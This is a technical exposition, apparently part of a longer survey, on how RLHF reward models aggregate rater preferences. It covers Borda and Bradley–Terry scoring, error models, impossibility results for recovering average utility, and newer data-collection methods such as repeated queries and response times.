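Suppose again that scores are free, but that raters never compare some of the pairs. If everyone shares the same utilities and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the missing pairs do no lasting harm, because log odds add up along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 at each step, so the model correctly infers odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or a 69% chance that A wins. The resulting order is also the Borda order, because a response with higher utility has a higher win rate against every opponent.

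Long chains need more data. With 100 comparisons per link and nearly even choices, each link has a standard error of about 0.2 in log odds. A ten-link chain has a standard error of about 0.63, enough to make an even preference look like a 65–35 split. Additional chains between the same two responses reduce the error.

If raters disagree, the inferred comparison can be wrong however much data there is. Take the five raters again and drop one pair at a time:

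- Without B against C, A comes first and B and C tie, although every rater prefers B to C.
- Without A against C, the order is A, B, C.
- Without A against B, the order is B, A, C.

B ranks first with the full data, but A ranks first with two of the three incomplete datasets. A can also rank first when no pair is missing, if the developers collect more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair. Ge and colleagues note that an earlier proof that reward fitting can overrule consistent majorities relied on unequal counts of this kind, while their own example has equal counts.

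If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of responses, the data don't determine how the groups rank against each other. This is normal in RLHF, because raters only compare responses that answer the same prompt, and each prompt has between two and nine responses. If each response had its own freely fitted score, the scores for a prompt with two responses and one label would show only which response won.

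### What this means for deployed models

Everything else in a deployed reward model comes from its shared parameters, so the averaging in the Borda theorem has to happen across similar responses to different prompts. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that a model must give the same reward to responses with identical features. If the features sort the responses to a prompt into groups, and each group's score can vary freely, then the proof of the Borda theorem applies to the groups, and the model ranks them by the average Borda score of their members.

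Finer features split these groups and let the model represent more differences, but they also reveal cycles that no single score can fit. In experiments on three preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that an intermediate number of features often fitted best. This probably reflects limited data or restrictions on the fit, since with unlimited data a model could ignore the extra features.

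"Reward models compute Borda" is therefore a good description of how training handles disagreement when each label is one rater's choice. It is much less reliable for predicting how a deployed model will rank three particular responses to one prompt, because that ranking also depends on the model's features and on which comparisons the developers collected. If developers instead label each pair by the majority vote of many raters, the description is wrong, because the resulting reward model is closer to Copeland.

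## One shared standard judged with random error

The defence of Borda scoring as a way to average out mistakes works best when all raters apply the same standard, as they nearly do when checking summaries for factual errors. Each response x then has the same utility u(x) for every rater, and the aim is to rank the responses by utility.

### The identical-error theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores rank responses by their value u under the shared standard if raters' errors meet two conditions. A rater comparing responses x and z perceives their values as u(x) + e(x) and u(z) + e(z), and picks the response with the larger perceived value. The errors e must be independent and have the same distribution for every response. That distribution can have any shape, even lopsided or with several peaks.

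The rater picks x if e(z) − e(x) is smaller than u(x) − u(z). Let F(d) be the probability that the difference between two independent errors is smaller than d, with ties counting one half. Because all the errors have the same distribution, the same F applies to every pair:

P(x over z) = F(u(x) − u(z)).

F never falls as d rises, so if u(x) > u(y), x does at least as well as y against every opponent z. The difference between two independent errors drawn from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, so F(0) = 1/2. The two errors always have some chance of landing very close together, so F exceeds 1/2 for any positive d, and x beats y more than half the time. Averaging over opponents therefore gives x the higher Borda score, whatever other responses are in the comparison set.

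Raters can also differ in how careful they are. Each rater then has their own F, but the average of functions that never fall also never falls, so the order survives. This requires careful and careless raters to see the same mix of responses. Giving them equal weight still wastes information. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young 1994) shows that in a vote between two options, the best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is their chance of being right. If two members of a central bank's committee are right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of the time, each of the first two gets about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the others.

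The theorem also means that a reward model can rank responses correctly even if it assumes the wrong error distribution. A logistic fit ranks responses by Borda score however people choose, and with identical errors the Borda order is the order of utility. For example, if three responses have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, each response beats the next one down 76.0% of the time, and the best beats the worst 92.1% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes a different error distribution, but fitting it to these win rates gives scores of 1.19, 0 and −1.19, which are in the right order. It predicts win rates of 76.7% and 91.5%, both within one percentage point of the actual rates.

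Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that Borda scores recover the underlying order even when choices don't come from utilities, as long as a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity.

Under the same premises, most choices between x and y favour the one with the higher utility. With unlimited data, the best response is therefore also the Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule gives the same order as Borda, so none of this favours Borda over majority rule. The rules can differ only in how well they work when a premise fails and in how many comparisons they need.

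### Responses that are harder to judge

The premise of equal errors is doubtful. Almost anyone can judge a one-line answer to a simple question, while a long proof or a piece of code will get very different assessments from equally careful people. Suppose the errors are normal, but their spread (standard deviation) s depends on the response. Then

P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

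where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In the example below, B is the best response but is hard to judge.

| Response | Utility | Spread | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | – | 0.473 | 1.000 | 1.473 |
| B | 1.2 | 3 | 0.527 | – | 0.655 | 1.182 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.345 | – | 0.345 |

Borda scoring ranks A first. Raters easily see that A is better than C, so A gets a full point from that comparison, while B loses to C more than a third of the time because raters misjudge B so badly. B's Borda score would match A's only if B's utility were about 1.98, nearly twice A's. A reward model fitted to unlimited data of this kind would also wrongly rank A first.

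Wide errors pull every win rate towards one half, which hurts good responses and helps bad ones. If we reverse the signs of the three utilities, B becomes the worst response, with a utility of −1.2, but Borda ranks it above A, which has a utility of −1. This case is more worrying for a developer, because a bad answer that is hard to check can outrank a slightly better one whose faults are obvious.

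Majority rule does better here. With normal errors, the response with the higher utility wins more than half of its direct contests, whatever the spreads, so B is the Condorcet winner. But B's margin over A is tiny, and it would take about 950 raters for the majority to favour B 95% of the time. Lopsided errors can also lead the majority to choose the worse response. Suppose raters perceive A's utility of 1 exactly, while a third of them overrate B by 2 and the rest underrate it by 1. The errors about B average zero and its utility is 1.2, but two thirds of raters see it as 0.2 and choose A.

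Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a natural fix, a reward model that uses the normal formula above to learn both a mean and a spread for each response. However, comparisons may not contain enough information to determine both. Three responses give three win rates but four unknowns, even after fixing the scale and the zero point, so the example above has many solutions. Larger sets of responses can have more win rates than unknowns, but the answer still depends on the errors being normal.

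### Errors that more data cannot remove

Errors that aren't independent can be harmless. If a rater in a generous mood overrates both responses in a pair by the same amount, the two errors cancel. But Borda can pick the wrong response when some pairs share more of their errors than others. Suppose X has utility 1.1, Y has 1 and Z has 0, and all three have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Y is a corrected copy of Z, so their errors have a correlation of 0.98. X is written differently, and its errors are independent of the other two. Raters then prefer Y to Z almost every time, X to Z 78% of the time, and X to Y 53% of the time. The summed win rates are 1.31 for X and 1.47 for Y, so Borda picks Y, although X is better and every response has the same spread of errors.

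A bias that all raters share is worse, because no voting rule can correct it. If raters on average overrate response x by b(x), they choose according to

u(x) + b(x) + e(x),

and only the last term averages out. Suppose that X has utility 1, that the longer response Y has utility 0.8, and that length impresses every rater enough to add 0.5 to Y. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a single rater picks Y 57% of the time. A majority of 11 raters picks it 69% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 93% of the time. More data makes the developers more confident in the wrong answer. Their data would look exactly the same if Y really had a utility of 1.3, so they could only discover the bias by using something other than these comparisons, such as a check by experts.

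Even a small share of bad votes can leave an error that more votes won't remove. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) considers votes that scatter around one true order, except for a fraction ε that can be anything. It measures error as the distance between the estimated and true distributions of rankings. If each voter compares only a fixed number of the n options, no algorithm can guarantee an error below roughly ε√n, however many people vote. With complete rankings, the achievable error doesn't grow with the number of options. RLHF raters compare only a few responses at a time, so the ε√n limit applies to them, although it matters little when a prompt has only a handful of responses.

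### Condorcet's model of error

In Condorcet's model, unlike a random utility model, each vote on a pair is right with the same probability p > 1/2, however far apart the two options are. If a proposed order agrees with s of the M pairwise votes cast, then the probability of those votes, given that the order is true, is proportional to

p^s × (1 − p)^(M − s).

The most likely order is therefore the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Social choice theorists call this Kemeny's rule, after John Kemeny. He arrived at it in 1959 by looking for the ranking closest to all the ballots, which he meant as a compromise rather than an estimate.

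Young works through an example of Condorcet's in which the majorities form a cycle. Of 60 voters, 33 prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a. The order b, c, a agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 votes, more than any of the other five orders, so it is the most likely order despite the cycle. The Borda totals are 69 for b, 58 for a and 53 for c, so Borda also puts b first but ranks a above c.

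Finding the most likely order differs slightly from finding the option most likely to be best. To find that option, we have to add up, for each option, the probabilities of all the orders that put it first. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, observes that Condorcet wrongly thought the majority's candidate is always the most likely to be best, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate.

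Borda has the advantage when votes are barely better than coin tosses. Let k = p/(1 − p), so that an order agreeing with s votes has a probability proportional to k^s. When k is just above 1, k^s is close to 1 + s(k − 1), so we can compare how likely each option x is to be best by adding up s over all the orders with x on top. These orders all agree with every vote for x over a rival. Each pair of other options appears in either order equally often, so the votes between them add the same constant for every x. The sums therefore differ only through the number of pairwise votes for x, which is its Borda total.

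In the five-rater example, three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The order A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 pairwise votes, more than any other order, so Kemeny's rule puts A first. If all six orders were equally likely before the vote, the chance that each response is best depends on p as follows.

| Chance that each vote is right | A is best | B is best | C is best |
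|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40.2% | 43.8% | 16.0% |
| 60% | 47.4% | 46.5% | 6.1% |
| 70% | 62.0% | 37.4% | 0.5% |

Borda's winner, B, is the better guess if each vote has less than a 59.4% chance of being right. With fifty raters who split in the same proportions, the threshold drops to 51.0%. Under Condorcet's model, Borda is best at finding the top response only when votes are few or very unreliable.

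But the model is hard to believe for AI responses, since raters surely make fewer mistakes when one response is much better than the other. If fifty raters were each right 60% of the time, they would all prefer B to C less than once in a hundred billion tries. The Bradley–Terry model allows for easy pairs, and when fitted to the same rankings, it ranks B first for any number of raters. So whether A or B is the better estimate depends on how error varies with the gap in quality. With many raters, Bradley–Terry fails too, because it predicts that 42% prefer A to B when 60% do. A developer who found this pattern in a large sample should start to doubt that the raters share one standard.

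### Voting rules as best guesses

Conitzer and Sandholm first asked in 2005 whether a given voting rule's outcome is the most likely truth under some model of voter error. There is such a model for Borda's winner. Suppose each voter gives the truly best option j Borda points with probability proportional to 2^j, and orders the other options at random. With three options, the best one then comes first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Multiplying over all the voters, the probability of the ballots is proportional to 2 raised to the best option's Borda total, so the option with the most points is the most likely to be best.

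This is weak support for Borda, because the error model is strange. It supposes that raters can recognise the best response to some degree but see no difference between the second-best and the worst. Still, some voting rules lack even this support. When voters err independently, the probabilities for separate groups of voters multiply, so if the same outcome is most likely given each group's votes, it is also most likely given both groups' votes combined. The Copeland rule can elect the same option in two separate groups and a different one when they vote together, so no model of independent error justifies it. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) note that many attractive voting rules fail in the same way, and they doubt that the assumption of one truth suits AI alignment.

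Berker and colleagues choose a rule without assuming any model of error. They split the raters at random into two groups, apply each candidate rule to both, and keep the rule whose two rankings agree best on average across splits. In their simulations with a true order, this usually selected the best estimator for the simulated error model. A developer unsure whether errors look more like Condorcet's or Bradley–Terry's could use this test. The test can't detect shared bias, because two groups of raters who all overrate long responses will agree with each other.

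### How many comparisons win counting needs

If Borda scores give the right order, the simplest way to estimate them is to count how many comparisons each response wins. Shah and Wainwright report that earlier work by Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) showed that this method finds the full ranking, given enough data, under Bradley–Terry and also under what they call a low-noise condition. Shah and Wainwright's own guarantee drops all such conditions. (They call the method Copeland counting, but it adds up individual wins, as Borda does, and not majority contests.)

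Suppose there are m responses, each pair gets N comparisons on average, and we want the top k responses. The difficulty depends on the gap in Borda score between the response in place k and the next one down. Shah and Wainwright prove that win counting finds exactly the right k responses, with a probability of error of at most 1/m^14, if the gap is at least

8 × √(log m / (mN)).

They also prove that if the gap can be as small as one seventh of that square root, every method fails at least one time in seven on some set of win rates. This is true even if the method can assume that Bradley–Terry holds. No algorithm can therefore improve on simple counting by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

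The constant is large, however. With ten responses and a gap of 0.05, the guarantee requires about 5,900 comparisons of each pair, while the proof of impossibility only rules out success with fewer than two. So the theorem shows how the amount of data should grow as the gap shrinks, but it is not much use for planning a labelling budget. It also defines the correct answer as the Borda order, so in the example with unequal spreads, win counting would reliably recover the order A, B, C, which puts the best response second.

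The theorem helps explain why it is hard to recover the whole order with Borda in Condorcet's model. If every comparison is right with probability 1/2 + γ, two neighbours in the true order have the same win rate against everyone else, so only their own contest separates them. Their Borda scores then differ by 2γ/m, which is 0.02 for ten responses and votes that are right 60% of the time. Random variation in all the other contests makes this small difference hard to detect by counting wins.

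### Borda on predicted votes

In virtual democracy, developers train a computer model of each person's preferences on a sample of that person's choices, then use the models' predictions as votes on new decisions. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, ask which voting rules are likely to give the same result on these imperfect predictions as they would on people's true rankings. In this setting, each voter has their own true ranking, and the errors come from predicting it.

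Kahng and colleagues assume that a predicted ranking follows the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair it orders wrongly. According to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), the Mallows model is equivalent to Condorcet's model, except that a voter whose pairwise judgments form a cycle judges every pair again.

Their first theorem shows that if one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. The necessary gap depends on the accuracy of the predictions but not on the number of options. Their second theorem covers all rules that rank options by pairwise majority whenever those majorities form a consistent order, including Kemeny's and Copeland's. For these rules, they construct elections where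 every pair has a large majority but prediction errors almost certainly change the outcome.

With three options and a 60–40 split, their construction is the five-rater example scaled up to a large population. If a ranking's probability halves with each pair it orders wrongly, predictions put neighbouring options in the right order two thirds of the time.

| | True share of voters | Share in predicted votes |
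|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 49.5% |
| A over C | 60% | 59.0% |
| B over C | 100% | 66.7% |

The predictions turn a majority for A over B into a minority. Voters who favour A rank B right behind it, so a third of their predictions swap the two. Voters who favour B rank A last, so their predictions seldom do. If there are ten options and the second group still ranks B first and A last, the predicted share for A over B falls to 40%. Borda keeps its order because the errors shrink all the gaps between its scores together. In the example with three options, the average points per voter fall from 1.4 to 1.17 for B and from 1.2 to 1.09 for A, and rise from 0.4 to 0.74 for C.

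This makes Borda good at reproducing the result it would give on the true votes, but that doesn't help someone who thinks a different option should win. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because one uses gaps in Borda score and the other uses the size of majorities. Their simulations, with 100 voters and 40 options, tested only Borda. It never swapped two options when the predictions were accurate, and with noisier predictions its mistakes became rarer as the true gap in score grew.

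The failure of majority rules also depends on voters having different true rankings. If they all share one, the better option stays ahead in every pair despite prediction errors, and with enough voters a majority rule also recovers the true order. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) is consistent with this. In simulated elections whose votes scattered around a single order, Copeland and Borda were the two most robust of five rules, and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, was the least robust. So Kahng and colleagues' result is no reason to prefer Borda to Copeland when raters share a standard.

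The result influenced a working system. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, each sometimes handling more than 100 donations in a day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe an algorithm they built over a year with donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and the non-profit's staff. Of the 23 participants who began, 15 completed all the individual sessions.

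Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. Lee and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstone model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then chose whichever of the two represented them better. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the system adds up the Borda points, using weights the participants set for the four groups. The dispatcher sees the top recommendations and their average rank in each group.

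Lee and colleagues chose Borda because it is relatively simple and because of the robustness theorem. Kahng and colleagues report that the models predicted about 90% of people's pairwise choices correctly, so some protection against prediction error made sense. In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Lee and colleagues credit this result to the participatory design as a whole. A comparison with human dispatchers can't show whether another voting rule would have done as well.

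## Telling random error from real disagreement

Averaging raters' choices removes much of their random error, but using the average to settle a real disagreement needs a separate justification. Developers therefore want to know whether raters' choices differ because of error or disagreement. They usually can't determine this from pooled pairwise choices with no record of who made each one.

### One win rate, three populations

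Suppose raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and x has a win rate of exactly 50% against y. Perhaps every rater is indifferent. But suppose instead that a quarter of the raters favour x by 3 units of utility, while the rest favour y by 0.623. Raters in the smaller group pick x 95.3% of the time, and raters in the larger group pick it 34.9% of the time, so the win rate is

0.25 × 0.953 + 0.75 × 0.349 = 0.50.

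Yet x's average utility is higher by 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 0.623, or about 0.28. If we swap x and y, the win rate is still 50%, but y is better by 0.28. More comparisons of x with y will not show which of these three populations the raters come from.

The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so although the smaller group's preference is almost five times as strong as the larger group's, it moves that group's choices only three times as far from an even split. If the smaller group favoured x by 100 units instead of 3, its members would pick x practically every time, and the larger group would only have to favour y by 0.69 units to keep the win rate at 50%. The average advantage of x would then be more than 24 units.

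If the chance of choosing one response over another rose linearly with the difference in their utilities, the win rate would determine the average difference. Halpern and colleagues explain that for any other curve, populations with the same win rates can have different average utilities, even with only two responses.

The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so very noisy choices come close to the favourable case. If β were 0.1, the population with a strong minority for x would give x a win rate of 50.7%, which is at least on the correct side of 50%. But that 0.7-point difference would exceed the usual margin of error only after about 20,000 comparisons.

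When an interface forces raters to choose, some of them may have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, let each rater prefer x, prefer y or have no preference, and assume that raters with no preference toss a fair coin. A win rate of 50% could then mean that all raters choose erratically, that half always want x and half always want y, or that everyone would have declined to answer if allowed. Any mixture of the three fits equally well. Lopsided results are less ambiguous. If 90% of choices favour x, for example, coin tosses can account for at most 20% of the answers.

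### The impossibility theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a better algorithm cannot solve this problem. For every algorithm that gives each response a single score, there are utilities for which the scores do not rank the responses by average utility, even if the algorithm has unlimited comparisons of every pair, each influenced by a hidden variable z.

The proof uses only two responses, x and y, where x is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, y is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, y is worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. Half the raters choose y in both populations, so the algorithm receives the same data and returns the same scores, which must be wrong for at least one population.

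The theorem assumes that a rater's choice is certain once z is fixed, that each comparison has a fresh z (so the algorithm can't link two answers from one person), and that the algorithm is deterministic. It allows any utilities. Letting the algorithm randomise would only let it guess. The logistic example above shows that random error by the raters isn't enough to solve the problem, even though people make fewer errors when they care more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reaches the same conclusion about learning average reward from anonymous choices.

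Under the theorem, an algorithm must fail on some populations, but not necessarily on all. Borda scoring still ranks responses by average utility if utilities vary independently and equally for every response, as in the identical-error theorem. Developers can't confirm from win rates alone that their raters' utilities vary this way.

Adding more responses doesn't help either. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) construct populations in which raters split 50–50 on every pair of responses, although one response has a much higher average utility than the rest. With β = 5, for instance, a fifth of the raters could give one response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else gives that response 0 and the others about 0.1. That response averages 0.2 and the others 0.08. If each rater makes only one comparison, no rule can do better than picking at random,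 and the resulting loss of average utility can grow in proportion to β.

The argument fails if each rater makes two or more comparisons, because a rule could then use patterns within a rater's answers. But Borda scoring ignores those patterns, so collecting more answers from each person would not help a standard reward model.

### Asking the same rater again

The most direct way to detect random error is to ask a rater the same question twice. Two answers from one person share that person's tastes but not, one hopes, their momentary errors. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into an exact formula:

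(rate at which two raters disagree) − (rate at which one rater gives two different answers) = τ / 2.

Here τ measures lasting disagreement. If a choice of x counts as +1 and a choice of y as −1, each rater has an average answer over many hypothetical repetitions, and τ is the variance of those averages across raters. It is 0 if all raters have the same chance of picking x, and 1 if half of them always pick x and the other half always pick y.

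The table applies this to the three populations with a 50% win rate. In all of them, two different raters disagree half the time.

| Population | Changes answer when asked twice | Picks x three times out of three | Picks y three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A quarter strongly for x | 36.3% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| A quarter strongly for y | 36.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% |

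Asking each rater twice separates indifference from conflict, and about a hundred raters would usually be enough to tell 36% from 50%. But two answers per rater can't separate the last two populations, so they don't show which response is better on average. A third answer does separate them, because people with strong preferences are more likely to give the same answer every time. With many answers from each person, developers could estimate each person's choice probability, and from that the difference in utility.

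A "no preference" button shows when raters see two options as tied. Repeating the question doesn't, because a rater who tosses a coin to break a tie looks just like one who is erratic. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who has to decide whether to average out disagreement, give different users different answers, or ask raters for more data. With only 512 pooled choices per question, the decisions were close to random guessing. Repeated answers and a "no preference" option each helped, but only the two together reliably led to the right decision. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so this result mostly confirms the theory.

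Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make random error look like a lasting preference. A rater can also make the same mistake every time, for example by always choosing the longer response without checking its facts. The formula counts that as lasting disagreement too, so developers still have to judge which stable differences deserve respect.

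### What measured agreement can show

InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on 27.4% of pairs, which could be all random error or all lasting difference. To apply the formula above, we would need to know how often a contractor would change their own answer if asked again. If that rate were 15%, for example, lasting differences would account for 45% of the disagreement.

Developers often can't calculate the missing rate even if some raters did see a question twice. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) write in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that preference datasets typically don't keep rater identifiers, so developers can't match up one person's answers.

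Agreement can be low even when everyone has the same instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel some of Anthropic's preference data. When it applied the same criterion as the original human rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers describe the 63% rate as similar to the agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and its raters. The mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness can't explain the other 37%, because both labels used the same criterion. But the human or the model could have made a mistake, or they could have understood "helpful" differently, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

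It is more informative to look at the responses and ask why people disagreed. According to Saravanan and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement often reflects unclear tasks, the style of the responses or refusals to answer, rather than annotation error. This is decent evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. It is weaker evidence that the disagreement is lasting, because a rater torn between a short answer and a thorough one may have good reasons for either and choose differently another day. Unclear tasks are a separate problem, which neither averaging nor personalising the answers would fix. If two raters understood a request differently, perhaps the chatbot should have asked the user what they meant.

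### Distributional preference learning

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues made an early attempt to deal with the problem, called distributional preference learning. It keeps the pooled data but changes the reward model to give each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single number. One version is the normal model mentioned earlier, with a mean and a spread for each response. Another, which they call categorical, outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced values. In both, the predicted chance that a rater prefers x to y is the chance that a random draw from x's distribution exceeds an independent draw from y's. Both are trained to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

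They summarised how much the hidden variables matter with a figure borrowed from regression, the explained variance:

r² = (variance of the mean utilities across responses) / (that variance + the average variance within a response's distribution).

A value of 1 means that a response's utility depends only on the response itself. The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a small Llama 2 model. At first the reward models could predict the rater's criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were deliberate provocations. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This hid the criterion but also made the conflict sharper than in the original data.

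With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method did detect that something was missing. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop appears in both versions, but the levels depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The normal version leaves 11% of the variation in helpfulness ratings unexplained and the categorical version leaves 37%, so the 11% can't be taken as the amount of noise.

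The researchers then tried scoring each response cautiously, by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. Suppose a jailbroken answer has a mean utility of 1 and a spread of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5. The jailbroken answer's 1st percentile is about −3.7 and the refusal's is about −1.2, so the refusal scores higher despite its lower mean. The table shows the results for reward models trained on the mixed data, tested on 187 pairs of one safe and one jailbroken answer.

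| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, scored by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, scored by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring with the categorical version cut the failures from 47 pairs to 25 but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Both versions did worse than the standard model when scored by the mean, so the improvement came from penalising disputed answers, not from the distributions by themselves. That penalty is sensible when the dispute is about harm, but if the request is for a joke, it would favour the blandest one.

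The method also doesn't separate error from disagreement, and it wasn't designed to. It gives a wide distribution both to responses that are hard to judge and to responses that divide people. Choices alone also don't determine which response in a pair is the risky one. If half the raters prefer x to y by 2 units and the other half prefer y to x by 2, we can say that everyone values y at 0 and opinions of x vary, or that everyone values x at 0 and opinions of y vary. Cautious scoring picks y in the first case and x in the second. Distributional preference learning avoids this ambiguity by assuming that a rater's utilities for different responses are independent, which is doubtful when raters have stable tastes.

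### Two different questions per rater

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly changes what data developers collect. In their 2026 study, Ge and colleagues assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and they represent each rater's weights as a vector θ of length 1 in the space of features. They also assume that, for any direction in this space, developers can find a prompt and two responses whose features differ in that direction.

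Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, which seems to contradict the impossibility theorem. Each rater compares two responses that differ in a random direction, and their choice gives an arrow from the rejected response to the chosen one. A rater's answers favour directions on their own side of the space, and by symmetry the average of those directions points exactly along the rater's θ. The average arrow over all raters therefore points along the average θ, which determines the average utility of every response.

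For example, suppose the features are detail and humour. A quarter of the raters have the arrow (1, 0), so they care only about detail. The rest have (−0.2, 0.98), so they strongly like humour and slightly dislike detail. If two responses differ only in detail, 75% of raters choose the less detailed one, although the more detailed one has the higher average utility. No amount of data on that pair would reveal which response has the higher average. But questions about humour show that most raters care mainly about humour, and since all arrows have the same length, those raters can't also care much about detail. The average arrow is (0.10, 0.73), which has a small positive weight on detail.

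This result depends mostly on the assumption that the arrows have equal lengths. That assumption rules out the possibility that some people care more than others about everything, which the data can't test. A developer could defend it as a fairness rule that gives every rater the same total influence, but it isn't evidence of how much people care. The result also depends on the even spread of directions. If developers had that spread, a standard linear reward model would also recover the direction of the average arrow, by the same symmetry. In practice, they compare whatever responses the language model happens to write, which need not be evenly spread.

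One comparison per rater still isn't enough to tell how much raters differ. If half of them have some arrow θ and the other half have its exact opposite, every pair splits 50–50 whatever θ is. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of arrows. In the example above, a rater who favours detail in one question will favour it in the next, so θ can be recovered from how each rater's answers are related. Developers could then look for responses that avoid leaving some people very badly off. The main proofs assume that raters never err, but the researchers state that the results on several comparisons per rater extend to noisy choice, including Bradley–Terry. Asking two different questions also avoids the problem of raters remembering their earlier answer.

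Another option is to ask each rater one question about the strength of their preference, such as whether they strongly prefer x to y. Ge and colleagues show that this also recovers the whole distribution, for almost any cut-off between "strongly" and "slightly", provided everyone uses the same one. Some developers already collect such ratings but then discard the information about strength.

### Best-of-three questions

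Pairwise choices also can't show which responses appeal to the same people. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study raters whose utilities for a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution, with any pattern of correlation. They prove that pairwise choices can't determine the correlations, but that choices of the best of three responses can. Those choices also determine the mean utilities, up to a common scale and an added constant.

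Suppose three responses A, B and C have the same average utility and the same spread. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair, whatever the correlations between the utilities. If the utilities are independent, each response is the favourite of a third of the raters when they see all three. But if A and B are similar, with a correlation of 0.9 between their utilities, C is the favourite of 45% of raters and A and B get 27.5% each, because A and B split the vote of the people who like that kind of answer.

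This is useful for predicting what someone will like from what they chose before. It helps less with the problem of average utility, because the model assumes a normal distribution. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the response that most people prefer in a pair always has the higher average utility too. This excludes the hard case that began this section, where a small group cares a lot and a large group cares a little. A correlation between A and B can also come from shared errors as easily as from shared tastes, so a single best-of-three answer from each rater doesn't separate the two.

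### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a rater's leaning starts at zero and wanders at random, with a steady pull v towards the better response. The rater picks x when the leaning reaches a threshold b, and y when it reaches −b. If v is the difference in utility, then

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

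which is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b. The average decision time is (b / v) × tanh(bv), which falls as the preference gets stronger in either direction.

Average choice times can distinguish the three earlier populations that share a 50% win rate, even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. With b = 0.5, so that β = 1, choices of x and y both take 0.25 units of time on average if everyone is indifferent. If a quarter of raters strongly favour x, choices of x take 0.20 on average and choices of y take 0.24, because the people with the strongest preference mostly pick x. If the strong minority favours y, the two times are reversed.

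Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility. They count each choice of x as positive and each choice of y as negative, multiply each by a weight that depends on the time taken, and average the results. They prove that, with the right weights, the estimate approaches the average difference in utility however preferences are distributed. They also prove that the threshold b can be estimated from the same response times.

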